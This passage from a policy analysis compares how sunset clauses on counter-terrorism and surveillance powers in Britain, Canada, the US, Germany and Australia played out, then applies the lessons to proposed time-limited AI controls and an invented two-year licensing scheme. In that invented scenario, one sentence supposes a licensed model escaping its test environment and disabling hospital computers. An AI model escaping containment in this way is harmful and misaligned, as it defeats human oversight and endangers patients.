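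One of the powers, exclusion, lapsed in March 1998, when ministers left it out of the annual renewal. The main causes were probably Labour's return to government in 1997 and the reduced threat after the IRA restored its ceasefire that year. The deadline made the decision easy to carry out, because ministers only had to omit one part of the act from an order they were already preparing. Without a deadline, the power might have lasted until Parliament rewrote the law in 2000.

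The Terrorism Act 2000 then made most of the remaining powers permanent. It covered all terrorism, including international terrorism, and dealt with the European court's objection by requiring a judge to approve detention beyond 48 hours. Parliament kept a deadline mainly for special measures in Northern Ireland. Asked by an MP to list Home Office sunset clauses since 1997, a minister named clauses in only five acts (Hansard, 2003). The one in the Terrorism Act was section 112, which limited the Northern Ireland measures.

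The powers had therefore been called temporary for a quarter of a century, but the annual votes had not ended most of them. They became permanent after the conflict that had justified them had largely ended. The act that replaced the temporary laws added safeguards but ended the yearly vote.

### Detention without trial

After the attacks of September 2001, the British government wanted to detain foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport, usually because they might face torture at home. Part 4 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 allowed the home secretary to hold them indefinitely without trial. Suspects could get out of prison by agreeing to leave the country, but many had nowhere safe to go. The government detained fewer than 20 people under this power.

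The power was due to expire after 15 months unless both houses approved an extension of up to a year. They extended it in March 2003 and again in March 2004, the second time after the committee of privy counsellors set up under the act had urged Parliament to repeal the power.

The decisive change came on 16 December 2004, when the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the power by eight to one. The court found that detaining only foreigners was discriminatory and was not a proportionate response to the threat, because the government believed some British citizens were just as dangerous but did not detain them.

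This ruling did not free anyone, because under the Human Rights Act British courts can declare a statute incompatible with the European Convention but cannot strike it down. The detentions therefore remained lawful in domestic law. The detention power was due to expire on 13 March 2005, less than three months later. To extend it, the government would have had to ask both houses to approve detentions that the highest court had just ruled against.

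The court ruling was the main reason the power ended, but the deadline probably determined when. If the power had been permanent, the government could have kept the suspects in prison while it prepared a new law. The power was not due to expire for good until November 2006. Even without a sunset clause, detention without trial would probably have ended, because the ruling made it hard to defend and the detainees could have gone to the European Court of Human Rights, but this might have taken another year or two.

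The deadline that ended the power also left Parliament little time to consider its replacement. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 on 11 March, after a sitting of more than 30 hours in which the two houses repeatedly disagreed. The act created control orders, which ministers immediately imposed on some of the former detainees.

### From control orders to TPIMs

Control orders applied to British citizens as well as foreigners, which addressed the court's objection that the earlier powers were discriminatory. The home secretary could require a suspect to stay indoors for much of the day, wear an electronic tag, avoid certain people and move to another town. The suspects were no longer in prison, but the government could now restrict people it could not have detained under the 2001 act. About 50 people were under control orders at some point between 2005 and 2011.

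Court rulings narrowed these orders without ending them. In 2007 the Law Lords held that an 18-hour curfew was unlawful because it took away a suspect's liberty, and in 2009 they held that suspects must know enough about the allegations to answer them. The annual deadlines never ended the orders either, and Parliament repealed them only after the change of government in 2010. The orders would probably have ended at about the same time without a sunset clause, because the act that repealed them did not depend on any deadline.

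The Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 replaced control orders with notices known as TPIMs. As passed, it limited a notice to two years and did not let the home secretary force a suspect to move to another town. Parliament restored the power to relocate suspects in 2015 and raised the maximum length of a notice to five years in 2021. It made both changes in separate acts, not through the renewal orders, which only moved the expiry date. Someone who read only those orders would conclude that the power had stayed the same since 2011.

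The first TPIM deadline was in December 2016 and the second in December 2021. Parliament extended the powers for the maximum of five years each time.

The third deadline was 13 December 2026. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026), published in October, covered the draft renewal order in its paragraphs for information. The committee drew the House's special attention to three other instruments, but not to this one. The order became law in late November, about two weeks before the deadline. The 2011 act allows extensions of up to five years, so the powers could continue until December 2031.

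TPIMs affect very few people. Two notices were in force on 30 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (1 September 2025 to 30 November 2025)* (2026). The government intends TPIMs for a few suspects whom it can neither prosecute nor deport, so low use does not necessarily mean that the power is unnecessary. The terrorism threat level was "severe" in October 2026, meaning an attack was highly likely in the next six months, according to the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025* (2026). A minister who let the powers lapse then would have taken an obvious political risk.

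The measures can be harsh even when few notices are issued. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Prisoner With No Terror Convictions Died After 'Unintentionally Cruel' TPIM Treatment* (2026) reported that the inquest into Akhtar Uddin's death in Wandsworth prison had found that the restrictions substantially affected his mental state. The finding came two months before the deadline, so Parliament had new evidence of the harm a TPIM can do when it decided whether to keep the power. One case cannot establish how often such harm occurs, but a review before renewal ought to examine this kind of evidence.

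### Twenty-eight days before charge

The power to hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days without charge is the clearest British example of a security power that ended at a deadline. The limit had been seven days under the temporary acts, and Parliament doubled it to 14 in 2003. After suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked for 90 days. The Commons rejected that in November by 322 votes to 291, with many Labour members voting against the government. It settled on 28 days, subject to annual renewal.

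Police held 11 people for more than 14 days, nearly all of them in the investigation of a 2006 plot to bomb airliners. Six were in custody for 27 or 28 days, after which prosecutors charged three and police released the other three. After July 2007, police held nobody for more than 14 days.

Those figures could support either side. The three people charged might have escaped prosecution under a 14-day limit, although police could perhaps have found enough evidence sooner if they had needed to. The three people released were held for almost a month without charge. Parliament renewed the power in 2007, 2008 and 2009 although its use was declining. Gordon Brown's government tried to raise the limit to 42 days in 2008 but gave up after the House of Lords rejected the proposal by 309 votes to 118.

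The coalition that took office in May 2010 renewed the power for only six months while it reviewed counter-terrorism law. It then let the power lapse in January 2011, and the limit returned to 14 days. Baroness Neville-Jones, a minister responsible for security, had complained in 2009 that the Lords lacked the information to let the power lapse, so the review may have removed her objection. Her party was also now governing with the Liberal Democrats, who had opposed the longer limit.

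The change of government was probably the main cause. Police had not needed the extra time for more than three years, but that had also been true for most of the time Labour was renewing the power. Because the power had a deadline, ministers could then end it by not renewing it.

The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 later removed the 28-day option from the statute book, which gives unusually good evidence of the sunset clause's effect. The coalition was willing and able to pass a law ending the option, so without the clause the longer limit would probably have lasted until 2012. The clause seems to have brought the end of the power forward by more than a year.

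Ministers also prepared emergency bills that could restore the 28-day limit if police needed it after an attack. This made the lapse less risky for the government, which could tell critics that Parliament could bring the power back after a short debate. Parliament has not done so. But the current 14-day limit is still twice the maximum under the "temporary" acts of 1974 to 2000, so the lapse reversed only the latest increase.

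### Whether the powers would have ended anyway

A sunset clause matters most when the power would have continued without it. The table gives a judgment on whether each of these powers would have continued, based on who wanted it to end and whether they could have repealed it.

| Ending | Main cause | Probable result without a deadline | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's two powers, 2007 | Government without a majority | Both continue | Revived in 2013 |
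| Canada's two powers, 2018 | Replacement bill not ready | Both continue until 2019 | One revived, one repealed |
| Canada's preventive arrest, 2024 | Disuse | Continues | No known revival |
| British exclusion power, 1998 | New government and a reduced threat | Ends by 2000 | Not revived |
| British detention without trial, 2005 | Court ruling | Ends later | Replaced by control orders |
| British 28-day detention, 2011 | New government | Ends in 2012 | Not revived |
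| British control orders, 2011 | New government | End at about the same time | Replaced by TPIMs |

The British powers ended for other reasons, and their deadlines mostly affected when they ended. In Canada, the deadlines were probably the reason powers lapsed in 2007 and 2024, but one of those lapses was temporary and the other ended a power the police had never used.

Disuse seems to make a power more likely to lapse, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Canada's government spent six years trying to recover two powers that police had not used, and Parliament re-enacted preventive arrest in 2019 although police had never used it since its creation in 2001. In 2024, by contrast, no one in government or Parliament was prepared to spend time on it.

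Control of the lower house matters more. In these cases, a government that asked the Commons to extend an existing power lost only once, in Canada in 2007, when it had no majority. The British government had a majority when it lost the 2005 vote on 90-day detention, but it was asking for a new power. The Labour members who rebelled accepted a 28-day limit instead and did not defeat any of its renewals.

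## Design features that go with expiry

Molloy and colleagues argue that drafting and review determine what happens at a deadline. If so, well-designed sunset clauses should end more powers than weak ones. No published study seems to test one design feature at a time. Vermeulen and colleagues compared laws from five countries. Blackbourn compared two Australian laws with three British ones and concluded that their sunset clauses did not enable parliament to hold the government to account. The national records allow a rough test of the separate features.

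### Fourteen powers and 65 deadlines

The table combines powers that faced the same votes and had the same outcome. "Not tested" means the power never lapsed, so no savings clause had to take effect. The table leaves out Britain's temporary acts of 1974 to 2000 because their renewals, more than twenty in all, would dominate the count.

| Power | Deadlines | Outcome | Who could extend it | Independent review | Evidence of use | Savings clause | Similar power available |
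|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 14 PATRIOT Act sections | 3 | Permanent, 2006 | Congress, by statute | Very limited | Varied by section | Not tested | Older surveillance rules |
| US: section 215, roving wiretaps, lone wolf rule | 10 | Lapsed 2015, revived next day, lapsed 2020 | Congress, by statute | Partial | 61 records orders in 2019, lone wolf rule unused | Yes, with no end date | National security letters |
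| US: Protect America Act | 2 | Lapsed 2008, replaced by Section 702 | Congress, by statute | None known | In use | Yes | Individual court orders |
| US: Section 702 | 8 | Lapsed 2026 | Congress, by statute | Two oversight bodies | 349,823 targets in 2025 | Yes, for up to a year | Individual court orders |
| Germany: company records, IMSI catchers | 4 | Permanent, 2020 | Bundestag, by statute | Partly independent | 99 records requests by 2004 | Not tested | Phone taps |
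| Germany: postal records, home bugging | 2 | Dropped, 2012 | Bundestag, by statute | Partly independent | None against terrorism | Not tested | Full surveillance |
| Australia: questioning | 8 | In force | Parliament, by statute (once a minister) | Monitor, until 2016 | 20 warrants | Not tested | Crime commission |
| Australia: detention for questioning | 6 | Repealed, 2020 | Parliament, by statute (once a minister) | Monitor | No warrants | Not tested | New apprehension power |
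| Canada: investigative hearings | 2 | Lapsed 2007 and 2018 | Both houses, by resolution | Parliamentary committees | No hearing held | Nothing under way | None close |
| Canada: preventive arrest | 3 | Lapsed 2007, 2018 and 2024 | Both houses, by resolution | Parliamentary committees, none in 2024 | Never used | Nothing under way | Peace bonds |
| Britain: detention without trial | 3 | Replaced, 2005 | Minister and both houses | Privy counsellors | Fewer than 20 people | Not tested | Control orders |
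| Britain: control orders | 6 | Replaced, 2011 | Minister and both houses | Yes | About 50 people | Not tested | TPIMs |
| Britain: 28-day detention | 5 | Lapsed, 2011 | Minister and both houses | Government review | 11 people, none after July 2007 | Nothing under way | 14-day detention |
| Britain: TPIMs | 3 | In force | Minister and both houses | Yes | Two notices in November 2025 | Not tested | None close |

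Legislatures kept the power at 52 of the 65 deadlines (80%) and ended it at 13. Ten of the 14 powers are no longer available for new cases. That share is much higher than the 20% of deadlines at which a power ended, because most of the powers faced several deadlines and because Britain repealed control orders between deadlines.

Two counting choices slightly affect the first tally. The first three PATRIOT Act deadlines count twice because they covered both American groups. The April 2024 vote on Section 702 counts as a renewal, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Senate narrowly missed the midnight deadline.

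The count of ten overstates how much power governments lost. Similar powers replaced four of the ten, and agencies can still use two of the American groups in cases or programmes that a savings clause protects. The other four are Germany's postal and bugging powers, Canada's two powers and Britain's 28-day detention. Officials had never used the German or Canadian powers against terrorism, and police had not needed 28-day detention for more than three years. When these legislatures let a power in regular use expire, they protected existing cases or created a similar power.

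According to Molloy and colleagues, Finn concluded in a 2010 study that anti-terrorism laws very rarely expire. Nine of the 13 endings came after his study, so his conclusion was more accurate then than it would be now.

### Who can extend the power

A new statute is harder to pass than a resolution, so powers that need one should end more often. They did not.

| Who could extend the power | Deadlines | Endings |
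|---|---|---|
| The legislature, by statute | 43 | 6 |
| Both houses, by resolution (Canada) | 5 | 5 |
| A minister, with both houses' approval (Britain) | 17 | 2 |

The Canadian and British procedures are similar, as both require a vote in each house but no bill. The procedure therefore cannot explain why every Canadian deadline ended a power but only two British ones did.

Requiring a statute seems to matter in the United States, where the government does not control Congress. In 2020 both chambers wanted to keep three surveillance powers but passed different bills. A statute is a much smaller obstacle where the government has a majority. Britain's Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act was due to expire at the end of 2010, but Parliament replaced it with a permanent act about two weeks earlier, as Vermeulen and colleagues note.

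The clearest design mistake is to let the person who holds a power extend it alone. American presidents can do this with national emergencies, which have lapsed at fewer than 1% of their anniversaries.

### Short and long terms

Powers ended at six of the 33 deadlines that followed a term of a year or less (18%), and at seven of the 32 that followed a longer term (22%). All five Canadian endings followed five-year terms. Without Canada, powers ended at only two of the 27 deadlines that followed longer terms.

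This does not prove that short terms end powers, because legislatures often resort to them when they cannot agree. In March 2026 House leaders planned to extend Section 702 for 18 months, according to Holland & Knight (2026), an American law firm. Congress instead extended it for only ten days, and then for about six weeks. The disagreement explains both the short terms and the lapse.

The better argument for short terms is that they give a legislature more chances to end a power when political conditions allow it. Canada's first deadline fell in early 2007, under a minority government. If Parliament had set a ten-year term in 2001, the deadline would have fallen after the Conservatives won their majority in May 2011, and they would probably have kept both powers. But frequent votes can become routine, as seems to have happened with control orders, which were renewed six times.

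### A short list of powers or a whole act

Legislators find it harder to remove a useless power when it expires on the same date as a useful one. The lone wolf rule lasted more than 15 years alongside section 215, and Australia's unused detention warrants lasted 17 years alongside questioning warrants. Germany's Bundestag ended the postal and bugging powers only when it considered them separately from the rest of the package.

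A deadline on a whole act can also end safeguards, as the lapse of Section 702 did for Americans abroad.

The main risk of putting a deadline on only a few powers is choosing the wrong ones. Vermeulen and colleagues report that Bob Barr, a former Republican congressman, saw "no rhyme or reason" in which parts of the PATRIOT Act had a deadline. In Canada, the deadline covered two controversial powers but not the provisions that courts later faulted. A drafter could avoid both problems by putting a deadline on every new coercive power and requiring a separate vote on each.

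### Published figures on use

In the table, expiry is most strongly linked to whether officials used the power. The four groups of powers that officials never used against terrorism ended at seven of their 13 deadlines (54%), while the other ten groups ended at six of 52 (12%). Canada accounts for much of the difference, but even without it the rate for unused powers is 25%.

Publishing figures shows when a power goes unused, but legislators don't always act on that information. In 2005 Germany's government suggested dropping the postal power, and the Bundestag did so more than six years later. Canada's Parliament revived preventive arrest twice although police had never used it.

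Published figures on how a power is used also do little to end it if officials use it often. The FBI's searches of Section 702 data fell sharply as officials published more about them, while the number of foreign targets kept rising. Drafters who want figures to inform the renewal decision should require them well before the vote, with some evidence of what each use achieved.

### A reviewer outside the agency

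An outside reviewer helped to end Australia's detention warrants, but it took eight years. Blackbourn and McGarrity point out that Parliament extended the powers in 2014 before the review that was supposed to inform the decision. In Britain, the privy counsellors advised repealing detention without trial, but Parliament renewed it.

Canada's experience suggests that powers can lapse for reasons other than reviewers' opposition. In 2007 the two powers lapsed even though most of the parliamentary reviewers wanted to keep them. In 2024 preventive arrest lapsed without any review.

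Reviews have had more effect on safeguards. In 2005, after hearings in four Australian cities and 113 submissions, a parliamentary committee made 19 recommendations on ASIO's powers. The government accepted six fully and six in part, according to Vermeulen and colleagues. It rejected the shorter term the committee wanted and kept the ban on revealing that a warrant existed. The balance of parties in Parliament may have contributed to the accepted changes, so they are not clear proof of the review's influence.

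### A deadline after an election

A new government can end its predecessor's powers without admitting a mistake. Britain's 28-day detention power lapsed eight months after the coalition took office, and the power to exclude suspects from Great Britain lapsed the year after Labour won the 1997 election.

A deadline that follows an election has to leave the new legislators enough time to act. In the United States, members who have lost their seats keep voting until January, so the old Congress decides whether to renew a law that expires in the December after an election. It renewed Section 702 unchanged in December 2012.

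Section 702's surviving certifications last until March 2027, which gives the Congress elected in November 2026 a chance to set the terms of renewal, so supporters of renewal wanted to act before January. Senator Ron Wyden, who opposed early renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to achieving them (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

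Elections can also disrupt a review. One interrupted the Australian committee's work in 2025, and the new Parliament extended the questioning power without a finished report. In countries where governments can call early elections, a drafter could set the deadline a fixed number of months after a new parliament first meets, but the date would then be harder to work out.

### A rising vote threshold

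In 2001, Bruce Ackerman proposed a two-year limit on emergency laws. Ackerman (2004) proposed a stricter design that made renewal harder the longer an emergency lasted. In the version he described in The American Prospect, a president could declare an emergency alone for only a week or two while Congress considered it. Congress could then continue the powers for two months at a time, with a larger majority required at each renewal. The table shows the votes needed if every member took part.

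| Time since Congress first approved the powers | Share needed in each house | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| Two months | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| Four months | 70% | 305 | 70 |
| Six months, then every two months | 80% | 348 | 80 |

After six months, 21 senators could end the powers. A government with a narrow majority would need opposition support to renew them. Britain's Conservative governments could not have met an 80% threshold when Labour was voting against the temporary terrorism acts.

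A high voting threshold for renewal would do little to end emergency powers when the main parties agree on keeping them. In March 2021, 86% of the MPs who voted chose to keep the temporary provisions of Britain's Coronavirus Act. This also weakens the objection that a high threshold would make governing impossible, since a widely supported power could still be renewed.

None of the countries in the table has tried a rising threshold. The closest example is the fixed 60-vote threshold for ending a filibuster in the US Senate. It gave Democrats more power to block an extension of Section 702 in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program*. But the House also rejected an extension, and Congress had renewed the law at all seven earlier deadlines under the same Senate threshold.

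A small minority could also end a useful power, or demand something unrelated in return for its votes. The threshold might not last either. According to *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), a critical reply, Ackerman thought the scheme would probably be a framework statute in the United States. A later Congress could amend such a statute by the ordinary procedure. The scheme seems best suited to drastic powers needed for a few months after an attack. It would work badly for a permanent intelligence programme, because agencies would face closure every two months.

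### A limit on renewals

A limit on renewals prevents a minister from extending a power indefinitely by order. Britain set such a limit on its power to detain foreign suspects without trial, but not on control orders.

The comparison is weak because a court ruling ended detention without trial before the power reached its renewal limit. A legislature can also pass a new act when the renewals run out, as Britain's Parliament did several times with its temporary terrorism laws. The limit still has some value, because legislators can amend a bill and usually debate it more than a renewal order.

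### A plan for winding down

A plan for winding down a power can make legislators less afraid to let it lapse. The certifications under Section 702, which would remain in force after the law expired, probably had this effect on members of Congress who voted against extending it. By contrast, Britain's government had to replace detention without trial in a hurry.

The savings clause should have an end date, which the one for section 215 lacked. For example, a drafter could let existing orders run for six months and forbid agencies to add new targets during that time.

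Besides covering orders, a full plan would say which data the agencies must delete, who would check the deletion, and where staff would go. If agencies had to prepare this plan a year before the deadline, they could not argue at the last minute that closing the programme was impossible. The national records include no test of a plan this complete, so its effect on the vote is uncertain.

### What a drafter cannot choose

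Political circumstances were the main cause of ten of the 13 endings. In Canada, the government lacked a majority in 2007, and the replacement bill was late in 2018. A court ruling and a change of government ended the two British powers. In the United States, according to Vermeulen and colleagues, the Protect America Act expired after revelations about how broadly the government had used it. Disputes over surveillance preceded the 2015 and 2020 lapses, and the dispute over Bill Pulte's appointment preceded the 2026 lapse.

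Disuse and reviews explain the other three endings better: Germany's in 2012, Australia's in 2020 and Canada's in 2024.

The same kind of event can also strengthen a power. Britain passed its temporary asset-freezing act in 2010 because the Supreme Court had annulled earlier freezing orders, and it made the power permanent within the year. A drafter can decide how often such events will coincide with a deadline, and whether the power ends if legislators then fail to agree.

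### How far the comparison can go

Fourteen groups of powers are too few to measure the effect of each feature, especially when several occur together. In Canada, two powers went unused, had their own deadline, ran for five-year terms and could be renewed by resolution. The government also twice had no majority when they lapsed. Any of these factors could explain Canada's high rate of endings. Powers ended at 13 of 65 deadlines (20%) overall, or eight of 60 (13%) without Canada.

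The cases are also well known because people fought over them. Obscure powers may lapse more often because nobody defends them, or less often because nobody objects to them. For example, Australian police powers to seek control orders and preventive detention, which were set in 2005 to expire after ten years, received less attention than ASIO's powers.

Finding all the security laws with sunset clauses is difficult. Vermeulen and colleagues counted four Australian anti-terrorism laws with sunset clauses, while McGarrity and colleagues found two at the federal level. Vermeulen and colleagues searched a United Nations database of terrorism laws and concluded that Britain was the only European country to use such clauses. Their search missed Germany, which had already renewed its temporary powers twice.

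## Time-limited AI controls

None of the 14 groups of powers in that comparison concerned AI. American legislators have started to propose end dates for AI controls, but no control on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) appears to have reached a deadline yet. The bills show what would end and when, but we can only infer from the older record whether legislatures would let these powers end.

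### American bills with end dates

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft from June 2026, contains several sunset clauses. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

| Provision | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Federal centre for AI standards | Within 60 days | After three years |
| Safety plans that the largest developers must publish | Within a year | After three years |
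| Audits of those developers by licensed outside bodies | Within a year | After three years |
| Ban on state laws about developing AI models | At once | After three years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | At once | No end date |

The three years run from the day the act becomes law, so the safety plans and audits might apply for only two years. The draft also requires companies to keep audit records for five years, but the section containing that requirement lapses after three. A general federal statute preserves penalties for violations committed before a temporary law expires, but a company could probably destroy its records once the duty to keep them ended.

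If Congress let the whole package lapse, states could regulate model development again. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no expiry date, and the New York and Illinois laws also appear to be permanent. In Oh's model, whether a law is renewed depends on which law would apply if it lapsed, which here would be state regulation. Companies that dislike following several state laws would therefore have a reason to support renewal, while people who want stricter rules might prefer a lapse.

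A time limit does not always make a ban on state AI laws acceptable. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In July 2026 the same sponsors produced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would limit how long individual orders last. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90. The secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, by making a new written finding. Congress would receive each order within three days but would not vote on it. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no end date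 for the power itself.

This resembles the National Emergencies Act, under which presidents renew emergencies alone and almost never let them lapse. The FRONTIER Act has stronger checks, because the secretary would have to cancel an order once the risk had passed, and the company could challenge a final order in court. These checks would probably end more orders than the 90-day limit would.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI and forbid companies to release a system unless they took part. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban has no end date. If the programme lapsed, companies would have nothing to join. A court would probably then treat the ban as having no effect, but the text could also mean that nobody may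 release an advanced system.

That bill uses the temporary programme to prepare for permanent regulation. The energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days and update the plan every year. If Congress followed the plan, permanent controls would begin when the programme ended.

Stronger bills followed in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one that would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would let regulators limit how fast models' capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after enactment. If Congress gave that act a two-year limit counted from enactment, those measures would apply for six months. A drafter could avoid this by counting the two years from the day the measures start.

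### France's video surveillance trial

In France, a deadline on a temporary use of AI by the state has already passed. A law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed a trial of software that searches camera footage for events such as abandoned bags, dangerous crowding and people entering closed areas. The law did not allow facial recognition. The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

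An official evaluation found that the software worked much better for some kinds of event than for others. Parliament nevertheless added a two-year extension to a bill on transport security. In April 2025, after the trial had lapsed, the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. A bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then proposed allowing the trial until the end of 2027.

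The deadline mattered here because the government needed a new law to continue the trial, and the court could strike out that law. The attempt to revive the trial also fits the earlier record. But the trial gave the state a new method of surveillance, so it is a poor guide to controls on the companies that develop AI.

### Pauses and a national project

Proposals for a temporary pause in AI development often lack the fixed end date that a sunset clause sets. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, with no maximum. A statement the institute organised in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

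Under a condition like that, a ban continues if nobody acts. The condition also has the weakness that Gangur finds in vague conditional sunsets, because someone has to decide when scientists agree and how much public support is enough. A fixed date would be clearer, but it might arrive before anyone had solved the safety problem.

A temporary national AI project would raise the opposite worry, that the government might never give it up. The Hawley bill requires its testing programme to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". The bill does not specify how long the government would keep control of a nationalised company or how that control would end.

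### How AI controls differ from surveillance powers

Supporters of counter-terrorism sunsets expected fear to fade before the deadline. With AI, the danger may grow, because developers keep building more capable models. A legislature that created a power in 2027 might have better reasons to keep it in 2029, which would make renewal more likely and an accidental lapse more harmful. The danger may not grow, however, because safety methods could improve faster than the models' dangerous abilities.

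A law can go out of date even while the risk grows. The June draft covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a company could match a model that once took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations using 0.25 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the law would not cover the new model. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the threshold but not lower it. Under the Hawley bill, any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An expiry date would make Congress review the threshold, which is a good reason to include one even if nobody expects the power to end.

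The evidence would go out of date too. If a reviewer reported nine months before the deadline, as in the earlier hypothetical surveillance timetable, companies might release a new generation of models before the vote. The June draft partly addresses this by requiring auditors to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier safety finding no longer holds. A legislature could ask its reviewer for an update a few weeks before voting. Shorter terms would also keep the evidence current.

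Ending the legal power may also leave much of the practical power in place. When a wiretapping law lapses, agencies have to stop new collection once any savings clause runs out. But if a government had run its own AI project for two years when the law lapsed, it would still have the data centres, the trained staff and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It might not need a special law to keep running the model. To end such a project, the law would also have to specify who takes over the computers and what happens to the weights.

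A gap in controls on companies is hard to repair for the same reason. If a licensing power lapsed for three months, a company could start training a model that the regulator would have refused to license. Once the model existed, people could copy its weights, and reviving the power would not remove the copies.

An agency might use AI to help keep its powers. Under the Hawley bill, the energy department could demand a developer's code, training data and weights, and the sunset clause does not require the department to return or delete them. Officials could use such models to prepare their case for renewal, and an abusive government could use them to monitor its opponents. This is speculative because no legislature has faced the problem, but agencies already hold most of the evidence when they ask for renewal. Companies could use their own models to argue for expiry. Both advantages would be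 smaller if legislators had independent technical staff with access to the same models.

Lobbying is probably the strongest reason to expect AI controls to expire more often than security powers. AI companies have money and access to legislators, whereas terrorism suspects had little political influence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) notes that OpenAI published its own proposal for federal regulation in June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Hashim and colleagues report that AI campaign money in the 2028 election is likely to far exceed midterm spending. When a control is due to expire, companies might need to persuade only 41 senators to block its renewal.

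But companies do not all want the same thing. A large developer that already pays for audits might welcome rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford, or prefer one federal law to several state ones. Lobbying could then lead to renewal on weaker terms.

How often officials use a power probably also affects whether it lapses. A licensing office would handle applications all year and build up a staff, which would make it hard to close. An emergency power to halt a dangerous model might go unused for years, as Canada's preventive arrest power did, and lapse because nobody bothered to extend it.

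### A two-year licensing power

An invented example shows how much the wording of a sunset clause could matter. A country with two houses of parliament creates a power, starting on 1 January 2028, to license training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Its licensing agency can refuse an application or require safety tests and protection against theft. The table gives two versions of the sunset clause.

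| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2029 |
| Who can extend it | The minister, by orders of up to two years that take effect unless either house objects | Parliament, by a new act, for up to two years |
| Review | The minister must "review the operation of this Act" | An independent reviewer reports in July 2029 and updates the report in November |
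| Published figures | None required | Applications, refusals and safety incidents, every three months |
| If the houses disagree | No rule | One 90-day continuation, if either house has passed a renewal bill |
| After a lapse | No rule | Conditions on existing licences last up to six months, and the agency deletes companies' confidential material |

The outcomes that follow are inferences from how legislatures treated earlier powers.

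Suppose that over the two years the agency approves 40 training runs and refuses one, and no model causes serious harm. Under the weak version, the minister publishes a short review, credits licensing for the good record, and extends the power by order to the end of 2031. Few members notice the order, and neither house objects. The minister can extend the power again in 2031 in the same way.

Under the strong version, parliament has to explain why there were no accidents. Licensing may have prevented them, or the models may never have been dangerous. The reviewer could check whether the required tests had found faults that companies then fixed. Faults in six of the 40 runs would give parliament a good reason to renew. If the tests had found none, companies would have a stronger case for expiry, and parliament might raise the threshold or let the power end.

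Suppose that in October 2029 a licensed model escapes from its test environment and disables computers at several hospitals. Under the weak version, the minister can extend the power within days, and nobody has to find out why the licence conditions failed. Under the strong version, the November update covers the incident, so members can add the missing safeguard when they renew the power. They may still overreact, but the new term can last only two years.

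An incident may not be enough to make legislators agree. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards, citing a series of AI incidents that summer. Thirteen days later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Renewing an existing law should be easier than writing a new one, but legislators still have to agree on the terms.

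In the last case, both houses want to keep licensing but pass different bills, as Congress did with three surveillance powers in 2020. Under the weak version, the minister extends the power by order, which avoids a gap. Neither house objects because each prefers the existing law to no law. But parliament then has little reason to settle its disagreement, and the minister keeps a power that parliament meant to be temporary.

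Under the strong version, the 90-day continuation keeps licensing in force until 31 March 2030. If the houses still disagree, the power lapses. Existing licence holders must follow their safety conditions until 30 September at the latest, but from 1 April a company can start a new training run without a licence. If parliament revives the power that autumn, it may still be able to control the release of the resulting model, but the company will already have trained it.

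### When a needed control lapses by accident

A lapse is accidental if most legislators wanted to keep the power but failed to agree or act in time. This happened to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyberattacks. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it about six weeks later in the law that ended a government shutdown. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to a federal agency helped delay a longer renewal. The June AI draft would extend the act to 2035. The 2026 lapse of Section 702 was similar, though the surveillance continued.

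Short terms increase the risk of an accidental lapse. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one at each deadline, and that the legislature soon restores the power each time. Over nine years, a power with a two-year term would face four deadlines, and the chance of at least one accidental lapse would be 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34%. A power with a five-year term would face one deadline, with a 10% chance. Legislatures have a reason to vote often because AI changes rapidly, but each deadline adds another chance of a lapse.

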